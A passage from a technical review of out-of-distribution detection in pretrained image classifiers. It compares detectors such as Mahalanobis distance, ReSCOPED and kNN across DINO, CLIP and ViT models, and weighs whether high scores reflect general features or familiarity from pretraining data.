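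In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) examined how unknown images end up among known classes in a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet-1k. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the class token's vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each class had its own set of strongly active entries, and these sets hardly overlapped except between related classes, such as breeds of cat.

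They then took outliers from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, that the transformer had classified as plant pots. These images activated the plant-pot entries, while the entries for rosehips, an unrelated class, stayed close to zero. Across all classes, outliers activated the entries of their predicted class more weakly than true members did. Outliers therefore lie near the class they resemble but are separated from its true members on average, so some individual outliers may still be mistaken for members.

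### Frozen features without labels

If pretraining supplies the useful features, they should work without any further training on the known classes. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, using frozen features from several models, mainly the small, base and large versions of DINOv3. They also gave their detectors only unlabeled images from the known classes.

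Their first detector is a simplified Mahalanobis distance. Without labels there are no class averages, so it treats all the training features as one cloud with a single mean $\mu$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$S(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The second detector, ReSCOPED, looks at the neighbourhood of each feature vector. A small diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from the training features, supplies an estimate of $s(z)$, the direction in which the features become denser and how steeply. The detector then computes

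$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}$$

where $\kappa(z)$ measures how sharply the density curves at that point. For a standard Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)=-z$ and $\kappa=d$, so $T$ is the squared length of the vector divided by $d$. Typical members of the cloud have a squared length of about $d$ and a $T$ near 1. The centre of the cloud has the highest density, but its $T$ is 0, and almost no member lies there. ReSCOPED flags values of $T$ that are unusual among the training images, which avoids the trap that caught the generative models on house numbers, where high probability did not mean "known".

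For the small image collections, the researchers shrank every picture to 32×32 pixels and enlarged it again, so that a detector couldn't succeed by noticing a difference in resolution. A harder test used 200 ImageNet classes as the known set and two collections of close outliers, SSB-hard and NINCO, as the unfamiliar images. All figures are AUROC.

| Detector | DINOv3 size | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
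|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Small | 99.7% | 86.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Base | 99.0% | 92.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Large | 98.3% | 97.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% |
| ReSCOPED | Small | 99.4% | 86.4% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| ReSCOPED | Base | 96.8% | 91.9% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| ReSCOPED | Large | 96.9% | 96.9% | 85.5% | 91.0% |

Averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, the two detectors differ by 9.3 points at the small size, 3.7 at the base size and 0.5 at the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the features improve. The gap does shrink, but the Mahalanobis distance is ahead at the small size, behind at the base size and marginally ahead at the large size, so the simple detector isn't catching up with the complex one. On the small benchmarks the average gap never exceeds half a point, which leaves little room for it to shrink.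 The claim therefore rests on two outlier sets and three sizes of one model.

Comparing the rows by model size gives the first view firmer support. Moving from the small model to the large one raised the ImageNet-200 average by 18 points for the Mahalanobis distance and by almost 27 for ReSCOPED, while changing the detector never moved it by more than 9.3 points. The score distributions for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 also support this view. As the model grew, the known images spread out somewhat, but the outliers moved further outwards.

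An older version of ReSCOPED works directly on the images, without a pretrained network. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, it scores 81.4% against house numbers and 47.7% against CIFAR-100, the latter no better than guessing. The same kind of calculation on the large model's frozen features scores 96.9% on both. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, ReSCOPED's reported score is 94.3%, about two points below the 96.2% that Fort and colleagues reached by fine-tuning with labels.

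Language models showed a similar pattern. On one test, with sentences from film reviews as the known text, ReSCOPED trailed the Mahalanobis distance by 17.5 points on the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.2 on the largest. On a second test, with user requests, the two detectors were within a point of each other at every model size.

The Mahalanobis distance became worse at detecting house numbers as the model grew. Its AUROC fell from 99.7% to 98.3%, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.3% to 1.7%. The error rate is still low, but the easiest outliers should not have become harder to detect if bigger models simply had richer features and those features pushed unfamiliar images away.

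Earlier models did much worse on the same test. With base-sized networks and the Mahalanobis distance, Barkley and colleagues obtained these AUROCs:

| Frozen network | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 76.1% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| DINOv2 | 82.9% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| DINOv3 | 99.0% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| ViT with labelled pretraining | 94.2% | 86.9% | 99.9% |

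DINOv1 detected house numbers less well than CIFAR-100 images, which reverses the usual order of difficulty, and it fell far short of the 99.9% that SSD+ had reached without pretraining. Frozen features learned from a broad collection therefore do not guarantee near-perfect far-OOD detection. Performance also depends on the known set. In the last column, where house numbers are the known images and CIFAR-10 pictures are the outliers, every network scores close to 100%. This is probably because digits occupy a compact region of feature space, while CIFAR-10's ten classes of animals and vehicles occupy a wide one that outliers can fall into.

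### When fine-tuning helps and when it hurts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared six frozen, base-sized transformers using a larger known set, all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. The models were DINOv1, DINOv2, MAE (which learns by filling in hidden patches), two versions of CLIP, and SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP. The researchers scored the first three with kNN and the other three with the best of four scoring methods.

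DINOv2 with kNN ranked first, with an average FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted as known) of 29.27% over four standard outlier sets, against 54.23% for SigLIP. Zhao and colleagues call this comparable to NegPrompt, a method that adapts CLIP to the known classes, although NegPrompt's average of 23.01% is about six points lower. They also report 8.9% for DINOv2 on NINCO and ImageNet-O, two sets chosen to be harder. That figure needs checking, since it would mean these sets are much easier for DINOv2 than the standard ones.

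DINOv2 was then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k in the ordinary way, with the final layer trained alone for three epochs and the whole network for 40. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 86.0% and also changed detection.

| Outliers | FPR95, frozen | FPR95, fine-tuned | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 3.01% | 5.67% | 98.26% | 97.65% |
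| SUN (scenes) | 35.96% | 36.42% | 91.51% | 90.21% |
| Places (scenes) | 42.78% | 43.25% | 88.89% | 88.21% |
| Textures | 35.30% | 28.04% | 91.05% | 92.66% |

Detection got worse on three of the four sets. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the features losing generality and collapsing towards the known classes. The first view predicts this, because fine-tuning on the known classes rewards the network only for features that separate them.

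The losses are small, however. FPR95 rose by less than half a point on the two scene collections, and the gain on Textures was large enough to improve the average slightly, to 28.34%. Only one fine-tuning run is reported, so differences of half a point could be due to chance.

The same study found that fine-tuning can also help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues grouped the known classes into clusters of similar ones and gave each cluster its own copy of the network's last block. They also trained on blends of images, adjusting the blending to how well the network already recognised each class. This version of DINOv2 reached an average FPR95 of 17.01%, far better than the frozen model. Whether fine-tuning reduces, keeps or improves the features' generality therefore depends on how it is done.

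Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, found that ordinary fine-tuning helped. They evaluated 296 transformers, all ImageNet-1k classifiers, with varied pretraining and training settings. Their detailed results for ImageNet-21k pretraining cover 27 networks, each fine-tuned at two learning rates (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). The Mahalanobis distance worked better after fine-tuning in every one of these cases on NINCO, an image set from which they had helped remove known classes by hand.

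The two studies differ in the pretraining, the score and the outliers, so they don't show which of these decides whether fine-tuning helps. Fine-tuning may help after labelled pretraining on 21,000 categories because that pretraining arranges the features around those categories, and fine-tuning regroups them around the 1,000 that the detector needs. DINOv2's features may already suit a nearest-neighbour score.

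### A learning rate that broke the detector

The same 2024 study has the clearest evidence that a detector can depend on small details of training. The next table follows one of its networks, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. MaxLogit scores an image by its largest logit, and the synthetic images are simple, such as noise and plain colours. All detection figures are FPR95.

| Stage | ImageNet-1k accuracy | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, MaxLogit | Synthetic, Mahalanobis | Synthetic, MaxLogit |
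|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 41.9% | – | 71.5% | – |
| Fine-tuned at rate 0.01 | 84.5% | 31.9% | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned at rate 0.03 | 83.9% | 34.1% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

Tripling the learning rate lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and worsened the NINCO result by about two points, but the Mahalanobis detector went from rejecting every synthetic image to accepting almost half of them. The same pattern appeared across the 14 networks for which Müller and Hein had pretraining results with the stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. FPR95 on the synthetic images was 0% to 1% at the lower rate and 27.5% to 83.1% at the higher rate. Testing accuracy and the harder outliers would have given little warning of this failure.

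Which score works best also depends on the outliers. For the network in the third row of the table, the Mahalanobis distance is better on NINCO and MaxLogit is far better on the synthetic images. The choice of score matters too for Zhao and colleagues' frozen DINOv2, whose average FPR95 is 29.27% for kNN, 40.85% for MSP and 51.96% for the energy score, which combines all the logits.

Detection also depends on pretraining. Transformers that started from CLIP often accepted more than 90% of outliers under the Mahalanobis distance, even when they classified ImageNet as accurately as transformers that detected outliers well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, had already found similar variation at ImageNet scale. Their transformer did best with the Mahalanobis distance and with their own score, which combines the logits with unusual directions in the feature vector. The transformer beat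 the convolutional BiT on most outlier sets but did less well on Textures. They suspect that it responds strongly to local patches, which a close-up of a surface can share with a known object.

Anyone who holds the first view has to explain why, if the features really separate unfamiliar images, detection fails with one standard score and succeeds with another.

### Why the length of a feature vector matters

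Much of the answer lies in the assumptions behind the Mahalanobis distance. It treats each class as a Gaussian cloud and gives every cloud the same shape, described by the shared covariance matrix. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, show that this also fixes how long the feature vectors should be. If $z$ comes from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

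where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. With many coordinates, the chance variations largely cancel, so the length (or norm) of almost every vector is close to the square root of this value. Take 1,024 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so nearly all the vectors are between 30 and 34 units long.

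Müller and Hein measured the lengths of the 1,024-dimensional feature vectors in SwinV2-B, a transformer. The lengths varied much more than a Gaussian would predict, both between and within classes, and very long or very short vectors were far more common than they would be under a Gaussian.

The problem shows up in a toy example where bus images have the feature vectors (10, 0, 3) and (10, 0, −3), and turtle images have (0, 2, 0.6) and (0, 2, −0.6). Relative to the length of their vectors, the two classes vary equally in the third coordinate. But their absolute variances are 9 and 0.36, and the shared variance is the average, 4.68, which is too small for buses and far too large for turtles. An outlier at (0, 2, 2) is more than three turtle standard deviations from the turtle average.

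Dividing every vector by its own length before computing the averages and the covariance removes the problem. Both classes then have a variance of 0.083 in the third coordinate. The distances below use only that coordinate. Like the earlier distances, they include the factor of one half in the Mahalanobis formula, so before normalisation an ordinary bus scores half of 9 ÷ 4.68, or 0.96.

| Image | Distance, original vectors | Distance, normalised vectors |
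|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bus | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary turtle | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Outlier | 0.43 | 3.03 |

Before normalisation the outlier looks more familiar than an ordinary bus. Afterwards its distance is six times that of either known image.

Real networks behave similarly. In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors had small distances whether or not they belonged to a known class. Detection got worse when Müller and Hein artificially shortened the outliers' vectors and improved when they lengthened them. Normalising the vectors also brought the spread of each class closer to the shared covariance matrix, cutting the measured deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3, another transformer. On NINCO, normalising reduced SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%.

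The synthetic images fit this account, since a picture with little variation tends to produce weak activations and a short vector. For a transformer pretrained as a CLIP model, the plain Mahalanobis distance failed 14 of 17 synthetic tests, while the normalised version failed none. CLIP's training compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths, which may be why the lengths are unhelpful in a Gaussian score.

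Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five outlier sets, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It did not help three of the classifiers, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with "augreg", a mix of data augmentation and regularisation. The transformers' vector lengths already roughly match what a Gaussian predicts, so normalising the vectors discards information without correcting anything, and their FPR95 rose by two to three points.

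### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the first view can answer that the score causes most of these failures. Normalisation changes how the detector uses the features but adds no information to them, so if a network detects outliers afterwards, the information that separates them was already there. Normalisation uses no outliers for tuning and helped 41 of the 44 networks, so it is hard to dismiss as fitted to the test.

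With the corrected score, the contribution of broad pretraining also looks more even. Müller and Hein's collection includes pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained only on ImageNet-1k and the other pretrained first on ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXt and its successor are convolutional networks, and the other two are transformers. The figures are FPR95 values averaged over the five outlier sets.

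| Architecture | Plain distance, ImageNet-1k only | Plain distance, with ImageNet-21k | Normalised, ImageNet-1k only | Normalised, with ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.2% | 33.6% | 44.6% | 24.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 46.3% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 21.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 47.9% | 41.6% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 51.5% | 39.8% | 46.7% | 32.5% |

The larger collection appears to help SwinV2-B by only six points with the plain distance, but it helps every architecture by 13 to 20 points with the normalised one. Accuracy on the known classes rises by only about two points. The convolutional networks also improve, which agrees with Fort and colleagues' finding that attention is not essential.

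The reply explains the effect of the score better than the effect of the training recipe, because a higher learning rate changes the features themselves. Even the repaired detectors are not near-perfect on all distant outliers. For example, normalised ConvNeXtV2-B wrongly accepts 1.3% of the iNaturalist images but 26.5% of the Textures images. The gain from ImageNet-21k could come from richer features, but it could also come from training images that resemble the outliers.

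The reply also applies only to images that nobody has altered to deceive the detector. Fort (2022) found in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* that small deliberate changes to an image defeat even the strongest of these detectors.

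## Second view: the outliers were already familiar from pretraining

On the second view, the network had already seen images like the supposed outliers during pretraining, so a high detection score may not show that it can notice unfamiliar images. ImageNet-21k contains airliners, so a network pretrained on it has learned what an aircraft looks like before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. When the network then places a CIFAR-10 airplane far from all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, it may simply be recognising an airplane.

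The argument depends on three premises: that pretraining included the test outliers or something like them, that this exposure raised the scores, and that the outliers a deployed system encounters will be less familiar than those in the test. If the third is false, the score still fairly predicts performance in deployment, regardless of how the network acquired its ability.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* that "OOD information leakage" can inflate CLIP's results. They point out that tests of CLIP often use common objects, which inevitably overlap with the classes it learned in pretraining. They want test sets from specialised fields, such as pathology slides and satellite images. Their survey does not measure the inflation experimentally, and it also allows for the opposite effect, in which a model mistakes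 an outlier for a known class because of something it learned earlier.

Other papers only raise the question of whether familiarity from pretraining affects detection. In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) expected it to matter but left open whether it would help or hurt, and set out to measure the effect. *OpenPatch* (2023), which works with three-dimensional data, raises leakage from pretraining as a concern, though removing the related classes lowered its results only slightly.

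### Same images, same classes, same kind of image

"Familiar" can mean that the pretraining data contained the test images themselves, other images of the same classes, or images of the same general kind, and each would explain something different.

If the pretraining data contained the test images, a network could do well by remembering them. Google researchers checked for this in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which introduced the ResNets that Fort and colleagues later compared with transformers. They found near-duplicates in ImageNet-21k of 687 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 890 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. Removing those images from the test sets lowered classification accuracy only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.2% to 90.7% on CIFAR-100.

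The near-duplicate counts come from a study that did not measure outlier detection, but they limit how much memory could contribute to it. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one outlier and one known image, that the detector ranks correctly. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, about 15.2% of pairs would include at least one near-duplicate. Even if the detector ranked all of those pairs correctly, it would need to rank 95.6% of the remaining pairs correctly to reach 96.23% overall, since (96.23 − 15.16) ÷ 84.84 is 0.956. Near-duplicates could therefore account for at most 0.7 points of the score, and the gain over the previous best was 11 points.

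Even that probably gives this view too much credit. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reports removing duplicates of its test images from the pretraining data, as does *How to train your ViT?* (2021). BiT's ImageNet-21k pretraining data apparently still contained such duplicates, yet BiT detected outliers less well than ViT.

Overlap between the pretraining classes and the outlier classes is harder to dismiss. Labelled pretraining trains a network to give all images of a category similar features, so airplanes may already form a tight group before fine-tuning, which makes them less likely to mix with the known classes. This could explain much of the improvement on near-OOD tests, where outliers and known images look alike and differ mainly in class. It cannot be the full explanation, because the smaller BiT model learned the same categories and still did poorly.

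In the loosest sense, the outliers were familiar if pretraining included similar kinds of images. For example, it may have included clock faces and signs but no cropped house numbers, and the network may use what it learned from clocks to distinguish house numbers from turtles. That could explain high scores on distant outliers, but the first view claims this too, since a network that applies old features to a new kind of image is generalising. The two views disagree about whether pretraining included the outlier images themselves or their classes.

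Miyai and colleagues count an outlier as familiar only if it resembles the pretraining data in both appearance and class. By that standard, they describe the low-resolution outliers used by Fort and colleagues as completely different from the pretraining data. The BiT counts suggest this description is too strong, because some CIFAR images are near-copies of pictures in ImageNet-21k.

### What ImageNet-21k contains

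Fort and colleagues did not compare the classes in ImageNet-21k with those in their outlier sets, but part of the comparison can be made from other work. ImageNet-21k includes all of ImageNet-1k, so it contains the 30 classes that Miyai and colleagues drew on for one of their outlier sets. They dropped four of these, "airliner", "ambulance", "parking meter" and "schooner", to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 they kept only 13.

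| Outlier set | Near-duplicates in ImageNet-21k (BiT) | Overlap in classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 687 of 10,000 test images | Clear for aircraft and ships, and likely for the other classes |
| CIFAR-100 | 890 of 10,000 test images | Extensive, judging by the classes Miyai and colleagues dropped |
| SVHN | No published count | Not audited; digits are not objects, but they appear on objects such as digital clocks |
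| Textures | No published count | Not audited; its classes are surface patterns |
| Places365 | No published count | Not audited; its classes are scenes |

The categories of ImageNet-21k are kinds of object, which suggests little direct overlap with digits, patterns or scenes. But a photograph labelled "toaster" may also show a kitchen and a tiled wall, so the network may have seen scenes and patterns that have no category of their own. *In or Out?* (2023) checks the overlap class by class for NINCO, the hand-cleaned outlier set. It divides the classes by whether ImageNet-21k contains them, into groups of 9 and 55, and reports that most models did better on the shared classes, but warns that the groups also differ in difficulty.

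CLIP learned from captions, so it has no list of training classes to compare with those of a test dataset. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) does report a search for duplicate images. Across 35 test datasets, the median overlap with CLIP's training images was 2.2% and the average was 3.2%. Nine datasets had no detected overlap. The highest, 21.5%, was for a dataset built from a photo collection that CLIP's training set also drew on. The overlap in classes must be far greater. Miyai and colleagues assume that most natural photographs count as familiar to a model trained on 400 million web images.

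For ImageNet-21k, the overlap is clearest on the near-OOD test, where pretrained transformers also improved most on earlier methods, which fits the second view. That view explains near-perfect scores on house numbers less well, because SSD+ reached 98.2% on that dataset after training only on CIFAR-100. Noise and plain colours also fit no object category, yet Müller and Hein found that, with logit-based scores, every ImageNet-21k model they tested rejected almost all such images.

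### One labelled image per outlier class

A second experiment by Fort and colleagues measures what knowledge of the outliers is worth when a researcher supplies it deliberately. They call the method few-shot outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, it works like this:

1. Compute feature vectors for the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images and for one labelled image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.
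2. Train a linear classifier on these vectors with 110 outputs, 100 for the known classes and ten for the outlier classes.
3. Repeat each outlier image often enough to balance the classes. Here the factor is (50,000 ÷ 10) × (10 ÷ 100), or 500, which matches the 500 training images in each CIFAR-100 class.
4. Score a test image by adding up its probabilities for the 100 known classes. A low total marks an outlier.

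The ten outlier images come from the classes that appear in the test, but the test images are different. The researchers tried the method on the hybrid transformer before and after fine-tuning it on CIFAR-100. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Labelled images per outlier class | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73% | 98.70% |
| 2 | 92.94% | 99.02% |
| 3 | 93.25% | 99.16% |
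| 10 | 95.73% | 99.46% |
| 100 | 97.70% | 99.67% |

The fine-tuned network scored 96.23% with no outlier images. Using ten outlier images in total cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%. Part of that gain may come from the change in scoring method, because the 96.23% used the Mahalanobis distance and the new result uses a classifier's probabilities. But the outlier images clearly helped, since each further batch raised the score again.

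The results in the column without fine-tuning are evidence against a simple version of the second view. That network was pretrained on all of ImageNet-21k and then given one labelled example of every outlier class, yet it scored more than seven points below the fine-tuned network, which was given none. It needed to learn the boundaries of the known classes as well as what airplanes and ships look like. But a single picture per class would be of little use unless the network already grouped other pictures of that class nearby, so the rapid improvement is also a sign of earlier learning.

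Fort and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic for teams that are willing to collect a few outliers, or that regularly retrain a system and can add each outlier they catch. Such a team still has to know roughly what kinds of outliers to expect.

### The names of the outliers

CLIP allows a weaker hint, the name of the outlier class without any images of it. Fort and colleagues used a CLIP model as OpenAI released it, without any training on CIFAR images. They put the names of the known classes and the outlier classes into one softmax, where the logit for each name is the match between its vector and the image's vector. They then scored each image by the total probability of the known names.

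In a toy version, the known names are "turtle" and "sunflower". A photograph of a house number matches them with strengths of 2 and 1, and a photograph of a turtle with strengths of 5 and 1. If we add the label "number", the house number matches it with a strength of 5 and the turtle with a strength of 1.

| Image | Highest probability, known names only | Total for known names after adding "number" |
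|---|---|---|
| House number | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Turtle | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Without the extra label, the softmax divides all the probability between turtle and sunflower, so it classifies the house number as a turtle with moderate confidence. Adding the extra label moves nearly all the probability to that label. The real AUROC results show the same effect.

| Known set | Outliers | Known names only | Outlier names added |
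|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.90% | 99.95% |

For house numbers, the only added label was the word "number". With CIFAR-100 as the known set, this label cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 7% to 0.3%. The two figures of 94.68% are identical because the known and outlier totals always add up to one, so swapping the two groups only reverses the ranking.

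A control experiment showed that the gain came from using the right names, not just any extra labels. The researchers replaced the outlier names with "the opposite of" followed by each known name. AUROC was 61.37% with CIFAR-100 as the known set and 71.89% with CIFAR-10, both worse than using the known names alone.

CLIP received no example images of house numbers during the experiment, so its ability to match the word "number" to a house number must come from pretraining. The outliers in this far-OOD test were therefore a familiar class to CLIP. This familiarity helped little until CLIP was given the word. With only the names of the known classes, CLIP scored 93.05%, below the 98.2% of SSD+, although SSD+ had the advantage of training on CIFAR-100.

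Later methods try to get the benefit without knowing the outliers in advance. Li and colleagues describe NegLabel, which takes many candidate outlier names from text collections, and EOE, which generates them with prompts, such as one asking for three categories that look like a horse. A longer list is more likely to include an outlier's true name or something close to it. Other methods give CLIP prompts built around "no" or "not". Li and colleagues warn that some of these methods may identify the outliers instead of inferring that they are unknown, which would inflate the scores and could cause problems in real use.

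### Familiarity as the ability itself

A good reply is that researchers define the task as flagging an image that belongs to none of the known classes, which doesn't require the image to be new to the network. The human tester in the CIFAR experiment also relied on prior knowledge of the classes, which Fort and colleagues call "quite similar to the kind of familiarity large pre-trained transformers gain". By this argument, familiarity is the skill being tested, so a network that has it deserves its score.

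Miyai and colleagues argue that many classifiers now start from models trained on web images, and that a user who uploads an irrelevant picture will often take it from the web. A test with familiar outliers may therefore be closer to actual use than one with the completely novel outliers that researchers once assumed.

How far the reply succeeds depends on the mix of outliers that a system will meet. Let $q$ be the share that are familiar from pretraining, and let $A_f$ and $A_u$ be the detector's AUROC on familiar and unfamiliar outliers. Because AUROC averages over outliers, the overall figure is

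$$A = q\,A_f + (1-q)\,A_u$$

Suppose the detector scores 99% on familiar outliers and 85% on unfamiliar ones. Its overall score is 97.6% if nine outliers in ten are familiar, and 92% if half are. Its score on a benchmark made up only of familiar outliers would be 99% either way. A photo-sorting service probably gets a mix close to the first. A laboratory looking for unknown diseases gets a mix closer to the second, or one with even fewer familiar outliers.

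Fort and colleagues ran one test in which the outliers were absent from the pretraining data. The known classes were ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, identified by short stretches of DNA, and the outliers were 60 groups discovered after 2016. The researchers pretrained a transformer without labels on sequences from the known groups and from other bacteria discovered in between. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose to 77.49%, from 64.75% for an earlier convolutional network. Pretraining can evidently help with classes it never included, although the change of network may account for some of the gain. The score is still far below those on photographs, but DNA is a different kind of data, so the gap may have little to do with familiarity. Adding one labelled example of each new group raised the score to 82.21%.

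### Why no detector can catch every outlier

The second view is sometimes heard as a demand for a detector that relies on no prior knowledge of outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that such a detector cannot exist in general. Their framework is the standard theory of learning from samples. A learning algorithm $A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ training images, all from the known classes, and returns a classifier. The test images come from a mixture $D$ of known images and outliers in unknown proportions. Detection is learnable for a family of such mixtures if, for every $D$ in the family,

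$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in H}R_D(h)\right]\le \epsilon(n)$$

Here $R_D$ is a classifier's expected error on the mixture, and $H$ is the set of classifiers the algorithm can choose from. The left side is the gap in expected error between the classifier the algorithm returns and the best one in $H$. The bound $\epsilon(n)$ must shrink to zero as the training set grows, and the same bound must hold for every mixture in the family.

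The difficulty is that the training images are the same whatever the outliers are. If a fifth of the known images are indistinguishable from a fifth of the outliers, and the classifier handles everything else perfectly, it must still either accept or reject the ambiguous images.

| Share of outliers in the test | Error if it accepts them | Error if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 19.8% |
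| 90% | 18% | 2% |

The right choice depends on how common outliers are, which cannot be determined from any number of known images. Fang and colleagues show that if the family includes every possible mixture, detection is learnable only for trivial sets of classifiers.

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for mixtures in which known images and outliers never overlap, so ruling out ambiguous images does not fully solve the problem. The result applies when the available classifiers have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), every image is rejected by at least one of them, and there is no limit on how many different images a classifier may accept. To succeed on every such mixture, the classifiers would have to be able to separate any selection of images from the rest, which classifiers of limited flexibility cannot do. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*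 (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the analysis to common evaluation measures and again proves several impossibility theorems.

These results do not apply to far-OOD detection as Fang and colleagues define it, where every outlier lies more than some distance $\tau$ from every possible known image. If the known classes can themselves be learned and the space of images is closed and bounded, the kNN detector succeeds given enough data. With enough training images, the $k$-th nearest neighbour of a new known image will be closer than, say, $\tau/2$, while that of an outlier will always be further than $\tau$, so any threshold between $\tau/2$ and $\tau$ separates the two.

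Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because it requires uniform learnability, meaning that one bound must hold for every mixture. They show that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker requirement of non-uniform learnability, though some conditions are still needed for detection to be learnable.

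The kNN guarantee requires only a gap between the outliers and the known classes in the space where the detector measures distance, so it can hold for outliers never seen before. For a pretrained network, that space is its features, and pretraining determines which differences between images appear there. Pretraining on a broad collection of photographs makes it likely that everyday outliers will be far from the known classes, even if the collection did not include their class. It gives much less assurance that the features will separate two tissue samples if they differ in a way that was never needed to tell the collection's categories apart.

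## Does detection change when the overlap changes?

If pretrained networks score well because their pretraining data included the outlier classes, their scores should rise and fall with the amount of overlap. If they score well because their features are useful for any image, the overlap should matter little. A researcher could test this by pretraining a network again without the outlier classes. That takes a lot of computation, so published experiments usually keep the network and compare its scores on outlier classes that were in the pretraining data with its scores on classes that were not. But the two kinds of outlier also differ in sharpness, subject and closeness to the known classes, and any of these could change the score.

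### The same pretraining images, with and without labels

Miyai and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They took seven networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, froze them, and trained a linear probe on each. Two of the networks, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S), had learned from labels. The other five had the same architectures but had learned without labels, by methods that compare altered views of the same photograph: BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2 for the ResNet, and iBOT and DINO for the transformer.

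The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) or Food-101 (photographs of dishes). For familiar outliers, the researchers used ImageNet-30 and ImageNet-20-O, sets of 30 and 20 ImageNet-1k classes, and left out any class that matched a known one. These images came from ImageNet's validation and test data, so the networks had learned from other pictures of the same classes but not from these. For unfamiliar outliers, they used low-resolution collections from earlier tests: resized LSUN scenes, the iSUN scene collection, and whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was not the known set.

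The next table gives AUROC for the MSP score with CIFAR-100 as the known set, averaged over the three unfamiliar sets and the two familiar ones.

| Network | Pretraining | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Unfamiliar outliers | Familiar outliers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.7% | +7 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 76.5% | 74.0% | 74.6% | +1 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 76.3% | 74.0% | 71.7% | −2 |
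| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 68.7% | 51.5% | −17 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 75.7% | 74.9% | 90.2% | +15 |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 78.5% | 77.6% | 59.0% | −19 |
| ViT-S | DINO | 76.5% | 76.6% | 60.3% | −16 |

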